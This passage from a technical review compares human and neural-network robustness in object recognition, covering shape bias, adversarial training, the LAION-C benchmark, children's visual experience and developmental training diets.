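Texture is one such shortcut. Given a cue-conflict picture of an elephant with a lion's texture, most people answer "elephant" and a standard network usually answers "lion". Researchers summarise this tendency as *shape bias*, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes as

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

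where the two numbers count the answers that match the picture's shape and its texture. Answers that match neither drop out, which makes the measure easy to misread. A model that gives 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 others has a shape bias of 25%. If 40 of its texture answers turn into other wrong answers, its shape bias rises to 50%, although it recognises no more shapes than before. The same paper shows examples in which the transferred "texture" contains outlines of the object it came from, so some answers that count as texture may really reflect shape.

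Many researchers hoped that a model with a more human-like shape bias would also have more human-like robustness. Adversarial training is a good test of this because it strongly raises shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues tested five versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and four adversarially trained with increasing budgets. Shape bias rose with the budget. Error consistency with people also rose, from 0.178 to 0.240, but accuracy over the 17 test sets fell from 54.5% to 50.1%, after a negligible gain at the smallest budget.

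Gavrikov and colleagues extended the test to other networks and to both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Each pair of numbers below gives a network's accuracy, in percent, with ordinary training and with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | XCiT-S12 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 83.6 → 29.3 | 98.9 → 47.6 | 66.1 |
| Uniform noise | 38.0 → 26.3 | 55.6 → 40.5 | 55.4 |
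| High-pass | 33.7 → 30.7 | 69.8 → 37.0 | 46.4 |
| Rotation | 73.9 → 64.1 | 81.4 → 70.7 | 84.5 |
| Blur | 39.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 39.8 | 56.1 |
| Eidolon I | 49.1 → 64.3 | 55.1 → 66.5 | 60.8 |
| Silhouettes | 48.1 → 58.8 | 61.9 → 63.8 | 75.3 |
| Cue conflict, by shape | 17.4 → 43.1 | 25.6 → 46.8 | 77.6 |

Adversarial training more than doubled how often ResNet-50 named the shape in cue-conflict pictures, and it improved the network's results on silhouettes and one kind of eidolon. It also lowered the network's score on low-contrast pictures by 54 points, while people had far less trouble with them. The transformer clearly beat people on low contrast and high-pass filtering before adversarial training but did worse than them afterwards. So a network can become more human in its use of shape and resist small worst-case changes, yet become less robust to distortions that no adversary chose.

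Gavrikov and colleagues offer an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of patterns that range from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Attacks on ordinary networks can exploit the fine detail, so adversarial training teaches a network to rely on it less. Shape bias rises because textures consist largely of fine detail, while overall shapes need low frequencies. The altered training pictures keep almost the same mix of frequencies as the originals, so they don't prepare the network for distortions that change the mix, such as noise or reduced contrast.

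The explanation fits high-pass filtering well, because the filter leaves only the detail that the network has learned not to use. It fits blur less well, because a network that relies on low frequencies should be more accurate when blur removes the high ones, but ResNet-50's accuracy hardly changed and the transformer's fell by 7 points. The researchers also acknowledge that the explanation doesn't account for why adversarial training improved the convolutional networks' accuracy on repainted photographs but lowered the transformer's.

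Shape bias does not reliably predict human-like errors either. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) fine-tuned a ResNet and a vision transformer on altered images. Shape bias rose in both models, but the ResNet's errors became less consistent with people's, and the consistency of the transformer's errors with people's did not change significantly.

### Shape bias in larger models

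Larger models have come closer to people on this measure without adversarial training. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) built ViT-22B, a vision transformer more than five times the size of the largest comparable one before it. They report that its relative reliance on shape and texture was closer to people's than that of any earlier model, and that robustness also improved with scale. This fits the idea that larger models become more human-like, but it is evidence more about network size than about training data. Given the results with adversarial training, the improved robustness also should not be inferred from the shape bias.

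The shape bias of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, depends partly on the question. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) asked these models to name either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict pictures. A neutral question often gave results similar to a question about shape, while asking about texture changed the answers more. The models apparently rely more on shape but can still use some texture information. Handwritten prompts shifted the balance between the two cues without fundamentally changing which one a model relied on. An automated search found prompts with a larger effect, but it chose them using the test pictures, so it shows only that such prompts exist.

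### Rescaling distortions by human difficulty

An average over all strengths of a distortion mixes easy pictures with nearly hopeless ones, and the same setting means different things for different distortions. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, re-analysed the 2021 human data after placing 14 of the 17 test sets on a common scale. They converted each person's accuracy to a logit, as Taori and colleagues did for models, and calculated

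$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}}-\bar l_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

where the bars are averages over people and *s* is the standard deviation on undistorted pictures. People's average logit on undistorted pictures was 2.14, which corresponds to 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A blur that cuts accuracy to 75% has a logit of 1.10 and a Δ of about −3.7, and so does any other distortion that cuts accuracy to 75%.

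A clustering method sorted the distortion levels into four groups by difficulty: negligible, mild, strong and extreme. People were only guessing at the extreme levels, so the researchers excluded those levels from the comparison with models.

They tested 31 models using two measures, error consistency and *misclassification agreement*. The second looks only at pictures that both observers get wrong and measures how often they choose the same wrong answer, beyond chance. For example, a person and a model agree if both call a blurred bear a dog. The researchers averaged the two measures and divided by the same average for pairs of people, so a model with a ratio of 1 would agree with people as well as people agree with each other.

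At mild difficulty, convolutional networks and vision-language models such as CLIP aligned better with people than vision transformers did. At strong difficulty, vision-language models and transformers aligned about equally well, while convolutional networks aligned less well, with an error consistency near zero under blur and uniform noise. The paper's introduction reverses the ranking of convolutional networks and transformers, but its results section and abstract agree on the one given here. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network.

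The vision-language models did well at both levels. They had far more training data than the other models, nearly all of which had trained only on ImageNet, so the result is consistent with a benefit from web-scale data. But they also learned from captions, and the study can't separate the effect of captions from that of more data. It tested only two kinds of vision-language model, CLIP and BLIP, so it provides no evidence about newer ones.

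No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. Matching the distortions by how difficult they are for people doesn't make the models as accurate as people, so the ceiling on κ may still account for part of the gap. The ceiling may also be one reason vision transformers, which were often more accurate than convolutional networks, aligned less well with people at mild difficulty.

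Misclassification agreement is less exposed to this problem because it counts only pictures that both observers get wrong. Xu and colleagues plotted three distortions in detail: blur, high-pass filtering and low contrast. At mild difficulty, several models came close to human levels of agreement on these distortions. When a model and a person both misclassified a picture, they often chose the same wrong answer. The resemblance weakened at strong difficulty, and the gap between models and people was widest for blur.

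## Distortions that are rare even on the web

Noise and blur tested generalisation well when models trained only on ImageNet, where such distortions are uncommon. The standard test was ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet pictures at five strengths. But the web is full of grainy, out-of-focus and badly compressed photographs, so a model trained on web images has probably seen most of these distortions. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether the model generalises or has seen similar images in training, which was also the problem with testing CLIP on sketches.

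Instead of retraining CLIP without noisy or blurred pictures, Li and colleagues invented distortions strange enough to be rare even on the web.

### Six artificial distortions

Their benchmark, LAION-C, starts from 4,368 ImageNet photographs, 273 for each of 16 categories such as dog, chair and bottle. Each photograph appears under six distortions at five strengths, which makes 131,040 images:

- *Mosaic* replaces small tiles of the picture with pieces of other photographs that have a similar average colour. The tiles get bigger as the strength rises.
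- *Glitched* slides 4 to 20 rectangular regions sideways and moves the colour channels out of line.
- *Vertical Lines* redraws the picture in short line segments, each in the average colour of the area it covers.
- *Geometric Shapes* scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures over the picture.
- *Stickers* pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- *Luminance Checkerboard* divides the picture into a 14-by-14 grid and changes the brightness of its cells in a checkerboard pattern.

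At the highest strength, the shapes hide about 93% of the object and the stickers about 92%. The team chose that strength so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess, which gives about 6% accuracy with 16 categories.

### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues offer three arguments that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found similar-looking pictures. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C's distortions are familiar to these models, but they don't describe a similar search for LAION-C's distortions. Two of those distortions resemble photo mosaics and glitch art, which are established genres, and the team's glitch code drew on a public tool for making glitch images.

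They also argue that models' results suggest LAION-C is further from their training data than ImageNet-C, because models do well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C. This is the weakest argument. A picture can be hard because the distortion has destroyed most of the useful information, even if the distortion is familiar. The team also chose its distortions partly because they challenged models in early tests, so their difficulty is not independent evidence that they are unfamiliar.

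The last argument uses a measure called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Run through a CLIP image encoder, each collection of pictures has an average output μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the output values vary together:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term compares the averages and the second compares the spreads. Two collections with the same average and spread have a distance of zero. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

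This is the best of the three arguments because it compares both benchmarks directly with the training data. But it compares whole collections, not individual pictures. A collection of only sketches would also be far from LAION as a whole, even though LAION contains millions of sketches. If 0.25% of LAION-400M were photo mosaics, the distance would barely change, but a model would have a million of them to learn from.

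LAION-C's distortions are very probably rarer in the training data than ImageNet-C's, but the evidence doesn't show that they are absent. Some models are also trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture, a method called masked image modelling, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help with LAION-C's shape and sticker distortions.

### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students took the test in a darkened cabin. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the 2021 study, then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 categories. They warmed up on other distortions so that they couldn't practise on the ones being tested. Each student judged 600 pictures covering two of the six distortions, and the group made 11,400 judgements in total.

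The team tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that accept text and images. These two were tested on a sample of 48,000 pictures, with a prompt stating that some might be unrecognisable. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score on each distortion among the 16 vision models with published per-distortion results, and EVA-G is the one with the best overall average.

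| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
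| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | n/a | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 |

The best person still led on Mosaic and Glitched, though the half-point lead on Glitched was not meaningful. People also beat every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. Models were far ahead on shapes, stickers and checkerboards.

The paper's headline claim is that the best models now match or beat the best people. This claim rests on a separate comparison for each distortion, so the best model and the best person can change from one to the next. The 55.2% in the table is not any one person's score, since nobody saw more than two distortions. The comparison also favours the models, because only about six people tried each distortion, and the best of dozens of models will tend to look better than the best of six people. The conclusion still holds under a fairer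 comparison, though, since a single model, EVA02-L, beat the average person on all six distortions.

It is less clear that more training data is the reason. Networks trained on ImageNet alone mostly scored around 20%, but among models trained on more data, the amount does not reliably predict the score. A large vision transformer trained on two billion LAION pairs averaged 57.3%. EVA-G averaged ten points more after training on 30 million pictures and then on ImageNet labels, though it learned to predict the outputs of a CLIP model and so may have benefited indirectly from CLIP's web images. Among smaller transformers, one trained on the 14 million pictures of the full ImageNet collection scored 47.1%, and one trained on LAION's two billion pairs scored 36.4%. The LAION model divides pictures into coarser patches, which may account for some of the difference.

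GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored higher than the average person overall but lower on Mosaic and Glitched. Their explanations for their errors often included details that weren't in the image or were part of the distortion. For example, GPT-4o labelled a mosaic of a fruit as "butterfly" because it found butterflies in the tiles. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

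Two papers from 2026 are related but do not update these results. *Back to Source* (2026) uses LAION-C's distortions to test methods that adapt a model while it is in use, rather than to measure how robust a general-purpose model is. *DistortBench* (2026) tests 18 newer vision-language models, but asks them to name the distortion in a picture instead of the object. The best model scored 61.9%, GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%, and a majority vote of people scored 65.7%. The human score is based on only 233 pictures and has a margin of error of about six points, so the small human lead is uncertain. A model could also fail to name a distortion but still recognize the object.

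### How much information the pictures retain

Low scores on LAION-C would mean little if the distortions left nothing to recognise. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the large LAION-trained transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy on LAION-C, in percent, changed as follows:

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
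| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |

Most of the pictures clearly retain enough information to identify the object. The exceptions are at the highest distortion strengths, where even the fine-tuned model scored 48% on Mosaic and 14% on Stickers. The researchers suspect the model learned to use clues people don't use, so its scores are better read as an upper limit than a realistic target.

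The experiment also shows how much exposure to a distortion matters. After a model had trained on two billion ordinary pairs, training it on a few hundred thousand distorted pictures raised its average from 57% to 88%.

### Whether better now means less human

Li and colleagues conclude that better performance now indicates "super-human (in other words, less human-like) vision models", partly because models seem to use clues that people ignore. For instance, almost nothing of the object remains in the strongest Stickers pictures, yet some transformers still answer correctly, probably from scraps of background.

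They also measured error consistency, which is how much the errors of models and humans overlap beyond chance. It ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's text, or from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption. Both ranges are about as low as those for models from 2021, so higher accuracy has not clearly made the models' errors more human-like.

That does not show that models have become less human-like. Only one person judged each picture, so nobody can calculate how well people would agree with each other on LAION-C. The gap in accuracy also lowers the highest possible score, to only about 0.6 when a model as accurate as EVA-G is compared with the average person.

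Pooling all strengths of a distortion may raise the agreement score, because any two competent observers will agree on many easy pictures and many hopeless ones. Xu and colleagues found that a distortion's difficulty shaped people's errors more than its type did, which is a good reason to score each level of difficulty separately.

Outscoring people also doesn't show that a model uses a strange strategy. The model has to get some pictures right that people get wrong, but it could do this by applying much the same strategy more reliably. The background clues make a strange strategy plausible for Stickers, but Li and colleagues present them as a likely explanation and acknowledge that they haven't established which clues the models use.

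### Why sketches had to be in the training data

The LAION-C results seem to conflict with the retraining experiments of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, where CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions such as sketches when trained without them. If models can handle glitches and stickers they have rarely seen, it is odd that they need to train on sketches to recognize them well.

One reason is that the two studies use different standards. LAION-C compares models with people, who also find these pictures hard. The retraining experiments compare a model with how well it could do if it had seen the style. The results are similar by the second standard, since the fine-tuned model gained about 30 points from seeing the distortions. In both studies, models handled unfamiliar pictures to some extent but did much better after training on similar ones.

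The kind of change probably matters too. Shapes, stickers and checkerboards leave pieces of the original photograph visible, and models beat people most easily on these distortions. Mosaic and Vertical Lines redraw the whole picture, and the best person and the best model scored similarly on them. This pattern fits the idea that web-trained models are very good at recognising photographs from fragments but much less good at recognising objects in a new medium. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers just six distortions, and domain contamination remains possible because nobody retrained these models without mosaics or glitch art.

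### Thirty-six models and the size of the training set

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of more data, something LAION-C wasn't designed to do, by testing 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The title of their paper, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, is misleading, because none of the main tests searches for the change that would fool a particular model. The "attacks" are random changes of colour and brightness, two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, objects pasted onto artificial backgrounds, ImageNet-C, and the artworks of ImageNet-R. The researchers list the lack of gradient-based attacks as a limitation, and without such attacks their results are very weak evidence about worst-case robustness.

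They measured the failure rate, which is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. (For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R they estimated it from the drop in accuracy.) With *x* as the number of training images, the average failure rate in percent followed

$$\text{failure rate}=55.5-3.16\,\log_{10}x$$

so ten times more data went with a fall of about 3 points. Ten times more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, went with a fall of 13.4 points. But large models usually train on large datasets, so each of these figures includes some of the other's effect. When the researchers fitted both together, a tenfold increase was worth 12.5 points for model size and only 0.46 for data. On that estimate, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower the failure rate by about 2 points.

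The joint estimate may be too low. In each of two pairs of CLIP models, the networks are nearly identical and the main difference is the training data. In one pair, the failure rate fell from 27.1% to 24.3% when the training set grew from 400 million image-text pairs to 2.5 billion. In the other, which uses a smaller network, it fell from 41.9% to 40.2% when the training set grew from about 400 million to 2 billion. That is roughly 3 points per tenfold increase, which is close to the original figure and still a small improvement for so much data.

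The origin of the images also mattered. For a given number of training images, models trained on web-crawled data failed about 7 points more often than the others, although the CLIP models among them had the disadvantage of classifying ImageNet without training on its labels. The best model overall, DINOv2-G, learned without labels or captions from 142 million carefully selected images. These are some of the failure rates in percent. (SigLIP 2 is a newer model trained on image-text pairs, as CLIP is.)

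| Model | Training images (millions) | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | All six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 26 | 39.3 | 56.5 | 47.5 |
| DINOv2-S | 142 | 23 | 28.3 | 40.7 | 32.6 |
| DINOv2-G | 142 | 1,140 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 10.3 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 22,000 | 1,136 | 16.7 | 4.0 | 15.6 |

DINOv2-G and SigLIP 2 are about the same size, but SigLIP 2 trained on 155 times as many images. It failed much less often on artworks but more often on noisy and blurred images. Across all the models, failures on artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R) fell far more steeply as training data increased than failures on corrupted images (ImageNet-C).

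Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that this is because large training sets contain artworks but typically lack noise and blur. The claim about artworks fits the retraining experiments, but the claim about noise and blur conflicts with the pictures that Li and colleagues found in LAION. Neither study counted such photographs, but the web may have many that are mildly blurred and few as badly damaged as the worst in ImageNet-C. If so, some of ImageNet-C's distortions would still be rare in the training data.

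Zimmerli and colleagues also gave six people an untimed ten-category test using one of their masks. At the strongest setting, people scored 93.3%, a medium-sized DINOv2 scored 86.5% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26.2%. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on similar masks reached 87.2%, but it did worse on masks in new colours. People clearly outperformed the models on this test, although models had done far better than people on LAION-C's Geometric Shapes.

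The time limits and masks differ, and this test uses semi-transparent masks. The choice of models may matter even more, because the human comparison did not include the largest ones. In the main experiment, which used 1,000 categories, the medium-sized DINOv2 failed on 60% of pictures with the same mask, while DINOv2-G failed on 18%.

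## How much children have seen, and how robust they are

Models handle a distortion much better after training on it, so people's robustness might also come from practice. Adults have spent decades seeing objects through rain and dirty windows and in bad light. If that experience makes them robust, young children should do badly on distorted pictures and improve as they see more. Robustness in young children would make the amount of experience a less likely explanation.

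### Testing children in Bern

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann compared these possibilities in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*. They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, who made 23,474 judgements in total. Forty-eight of the children saw photographs with salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35% of the pixels, 46 saw eidolons (locally scrambled pictures), and 52 saw cue-conflict pictures mixed with ordinary photographs. Three adults took each test.

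The children did a gentler version of the adult experiments. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and they then had as long as they liked to point to one of 16 icons on a card. They pretended to be spies or detectives in training, and the experimenters told them the noise was salt and pepper that somebody had spilled. For the noise and eidolon tests, the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments.

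Accuracy rose with age, with the largest gain between the 4–6 and 7–9 age groups. But the youngest children also did worse on undistorted pictures, mainly because they struggled with certain categories. They recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on cars and airplanes. Relative to their own accuracy on undistorted pictures, the youngest children lost about as much accuracy to noise as adults did, and only slightly more to eidolons.

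That relative measure overstates the robustness of weak observers, since the accuracy of someone who guesses at random doesn't fall as distortion increases. But the youngest children also did well in raw accuracy, beating both ImageNet-trained networks in the study, VGG-19 and ResNeXt, on the more heavily distorted pictures.

In some tasks, children don't see like adults. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* (2024) describes four- and five-year-olds looking for parts of objects in two-tone images, which reduce a photograph to black and white patches. When the edges of a part were unclear, the children often chose something else with a similar outline, such as a hat-shaped patch in the wrong place.

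### Estimating how many images a child has seen

A five-year-old has already had five years of practice, so early robustness doesn't by itself prove that children need little data. Huber and colleagues therefore estimated how many images children have seen. For the youngest group, with an average age of 5.13 years, the calculation has three steps:

1. From data on children's sleep, they estimate that these children have been awake for 99.41 million seconds.
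2. A child's gaze rests on one point for about 390 milliseconds when looking at pictures, which makes 2.56 fixations per second. Multiplying gives 254.5 million fixations.
3. Many fixations in a row show nearly the same scene, so they also divide the total by 3, 24 and 60.

The waking time looks a little high. It works out at 14.7 hours a day, although the same sleep data have babies awake for only 11.5 hours a day in their first year. This matters much less than the choice in the last step, as these totals show (in millions of images, with the intervals calculated for a five-year-old):

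| What counts as a new image | Age 5 | Age 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Every fixation | 254.5 | 2,024 |
| Every 3rd fixation, about one a second | 84.8 | 675 |
| Every 24th fixation, about one every 9 seconds | 10.6 | 84 |
| Every 60th fixation, about one every 23 seconds | 4.2 | 34 |
| One a minute | 1.7 | 10 |

The last row is not in the paper. Huber and colleagues call their lowest estimate "a new image every minute", but they calculated it by dividing the number of fixations, rather than the number of seconds, by 60. One new image a minute would give less than half their figure.

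The models' data can also be counted in two ways, because training usually goes through the same pictures many times:

| Model | Distinct images (millions) | Images shown, with repeats (millions) | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.28 | 95 | 8 |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 | 115 | 26 |
| BiT-M | 14 | 420 | 57 |
| SWSL | 940 | 978 | 56 |
| SWAG | 3,600 | 7,200 | 35 or 45 |

Shape bias in people was 88% in the youngest group and 97% in adults. None of the models came close, and SWSL did no better than BiT-M despite training on 67 times as many distinct images. The published shape and texture shares for SWAG add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong.

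Whether children need less data than networks trained on ImageNet depends on how the images children see are counted. A five-year-old has seen about 200 times as many images as ImageNet contains if each fixation counts as an image, but only 1.3 times as many if one image is counted per minute. Children are more robust than these networks, but they may also have had far more data.

The comparison with BiT-M is just as uncertain. BiT-M was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old, and it was trained on 14 million distinct images, roughly the number a child of that age has seen at one image every nine seconds. The paper's text gives the rate as one a second, which doesn't match its table. At one a second, the child has seen at least six times as many images as BiT-M was trained on, so the network looks like the more efficient learner. If repeated showings count, BiT-M was shown more images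 than the child has made fixations.

SWSL and SWAG needed more images than children do under every counting rule. SWSL was only about as robust as BiT-M, yet it trained on 940 million distinct images, more than even the roughly 779 million fixations of 13- to 15-year-olds. SWAG was about as accurate on distorted pictures as that age group, but it trained on more than four times as many distinct images as they have made fixations, and used each image twice.

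Comparing people with each other avoids most of these problems. By any of these rules, a 28-year-old has seen six to eight times as many images as a five-year-old, yet both lose about the same share of their accuracy when images are distorted. So more experience after about age five seems to add little robustness. The study can't show how much the first few years matter, because its method didn't suit children under four.

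### Training models on child-like video

Web photographs poorly represent what children see, so some researchers have trained models on video from head-mounted cameras. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained models without labels on such video from individual children. The models learned features good enough to sort objects into categories and recognise new examples.

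Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, estimated how much video a self-supervised model would need to match people. He combined 1,301 hours of footage, or about 54 days. Roughly half was films, and most of the rest came from head cameras, including some worn by three young children. He trained models on all of the footage and on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of it, using two methods. Temporal classification trains a model to identify which five-minute stretch of video a frame comes from, while DINO trains it to give matching outputs for altered copies of the same frame.

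He then fine-tuned each model on 13 labelled pictures per ImageNet category, the number that people had received in an earlier experiment. With all the video, the models reached 43 to 44% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the right category was among their five best guesses. Orhan set the human level at 90%. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of viewing time, so he extended the line to 90% and read off the time needed:

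| Labelled pictures used after the video | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 13 per category, about 1% of ImageNet | 0.9 million years | 1.4 billion years |
| 2% of ImageNet | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| All of ImageNet, training only a final layer | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

Orhan rejects the bottom row as a comparison with people because they did not get a million labelled pictures. But the top two rows already differ by a factor of more than 100, and people had surely seen labelled examples of many ImageNet categories before they took part in the experiment.

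Extending the line so far also magnifies small errors. The billion-year estimate implies that ten times more video adds about 4.6 points of accuracy. If ten times more video added 6 points instead, the estimate would fall below 10 million years. The estimates for reaching human accuracy on the 17 distorted test sets of Geirhos and colleagues were even longer, at about 33 million years for temporal classification and over a trillion years for DINO.

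Two years later, Orhan reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023), he used 4,971 hours of video and increased the size of the network and the resolution of the images along with the amount of data. He fitted this formula to the results of 78 models:

$$A=(a_1+b_1\log n)\,(a_2+b_2\log d)\,(a_3+b_3\log r)$$

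Here *A* is accuracy, *n* the amount of video, *d* the number of parameters and *r* the number of pixels, and the *a* and *b* values are fitted constants. Because the three terms multiply, more video helps more when the network is larger and the images have more pixels. The formula predicts human-level ImageNet accuracy after 2.3 years of video with a network four times the size of his largest. With a small network and small images, the estimate is still 1 million to 100 million years.

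His case is much weaker for distorted pictures. The best model he trained scored 28% on the 17 test sets after fine-tuning on 321 practice pictures, and 39% when it also trained on 2% of ImageNet. He takes the human average as 72.3%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scores 55.9%. By his formula, reaching 70.6% would take 14.2 years of video, 25 times more parameters and pixels, and the extra ImageNet labels. Without those labels, the formula predicts 45%. Extrapolating this far is a guess, and it doesn't show that child-like video produces human robustness.

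Video from children's head cameras doesn't seem to have a special advantage either. Orhan and Lake also studied child-view video in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023). According to Orhan, he and Lake found that models trained on children's recordings performed about as well on ImageNet and its distorted versions as models trained on the same length of video from Ego4D, a large collection of head-camera recordings.

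### A developmental visual diet

Babies begin with blurry, low-contrast and nearly colourless vision, whereas models usually train on sharp images from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) changed the order and quality of the training images instead of their number. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and degraded each training image to match vision at a simulated age. One pass through the training set represented one, two or four months of life, depending on the version.

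Their program blurs the picture, mixes it with a grey copy, and removes weak contrast. For the contrast step, it splits the picture into spatial frequencies and deletes every component whose strength falls below a threshold:

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

*P*max is the strength of the strongest component, *C*ₜ is human contrast sensitivity at an age of *t* months on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ set how strict the threshold is at birth and how quickly it relaxes. At first the network gets only the strongest patterns, which mostly carry an object's overall shape, and it gets finer and fainter detail later.

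The diet greatly increased shape bias. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million images had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63%. One version of the diet raised these to 70% and 65%. A version that favoured shape more strongly reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about 4 points of accuracy, and the most extreme version reached a shape bias of 90%, which is within the human range.

Of the components tested separately, contrast had the largest effect. The contrast schedule alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three components together. Shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the simulated ages, so the order also mattered. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025), by a different team, also reports more shape-based processing after training in a developmental order. This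 supports the general idea but doesn't check the results of Lu and colleagues.

The diet also made the network more robust to distortions. At high strengths of noise, blur and bad weather, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network, and with defects such as pixelation it was three to four times as accurate. On blurred pictures the network roughly followed the scores of 20 people, but the team had no human scores for the 16 other distortions. The shuffling test covered only shape bias, so the robustness may come from the degraded training images rather than their order.

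The evidence on worst-case inputs is much weaker. Under a repeated gradient attack like the one used in adversarial training, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. But the perturbation budget was 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale and 31 times smaller than the common budget of 8/255. A network that fails on most pictures at this budget is far from robust in the worst case. The team also reports gains under "black-box attacks", but these add random noise rather than search for errors.

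### What image counts leave out

Children choose where to look, walk around things, touch them and see them move, rather than receiving a random sample of still pictures. They are also born with a visual system that evolution has shaped. Huber and colleagues concede that any of this could explain why children learn so much from so little, and add that dreaming and imagination may supply extra training images.

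There is some direct evidence that active viewing matters. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) found that general-purpose networks switched from relying on colour to shape when they saw many views of the same object. A child gets those views by moving. Counting only clearly new scenes would discard most of these views as near-duplicates, though they may be the useful part of what the child sees.

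The evidence that continuous video helps is weaker. Temporal classification uses the order of frames and DINO doesn't, yet when trained on all 1,301 hours of video, they scored within about a point of each other on ImageNet. Better methods might get more out of motion, but a model trained on recordings still can't control where the camera points.

Evolution's role is harder to test. Evolution can pass on the structure of the visual system and its ways of learning, but not stored images, so counting it as more training data is odd. Orhan thinks those who credit bodily experience still have to show that it carries enough extra information to close the gap, and those who credit evolution still have to show that building in human-like assumptions can close it.

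These objections weaken the claim that people have a better learning method than machines. But they give little support to the idea that people are robust because they have seen so many images, since they attribute robustness to the kind of experience or to what is present at birth. The developmental diet also suggests that the number of images isn't the explanation, because it improved robustness without adding any. However, it doesn't show that a network can learn as efficiently as a child. Lu and colleagues showed their network 1.5 million labelled images 300 times each, a total of 450 million presentations, compared with the 254 million fixations of a five-year-old.

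## Theorems on how much data worst-case robustness needs

A mathematical model of the data defines what counts as one example, which is unclear in a child's experience, and researchers can sometimes prove how many examples a robust classifier needs. Schmidt and colleagues proved such a theorem for worst-case inputs, and later papers often cite it as a reason to think that robustness takes more data than accuracy does. The theorem is correct, but it supports weaker conclusions about photographs than it seems to, and later results have changed what it implies about collecting more of them.

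### Two clouds of points

The model has two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, scattered around the centre of its class:

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g$$

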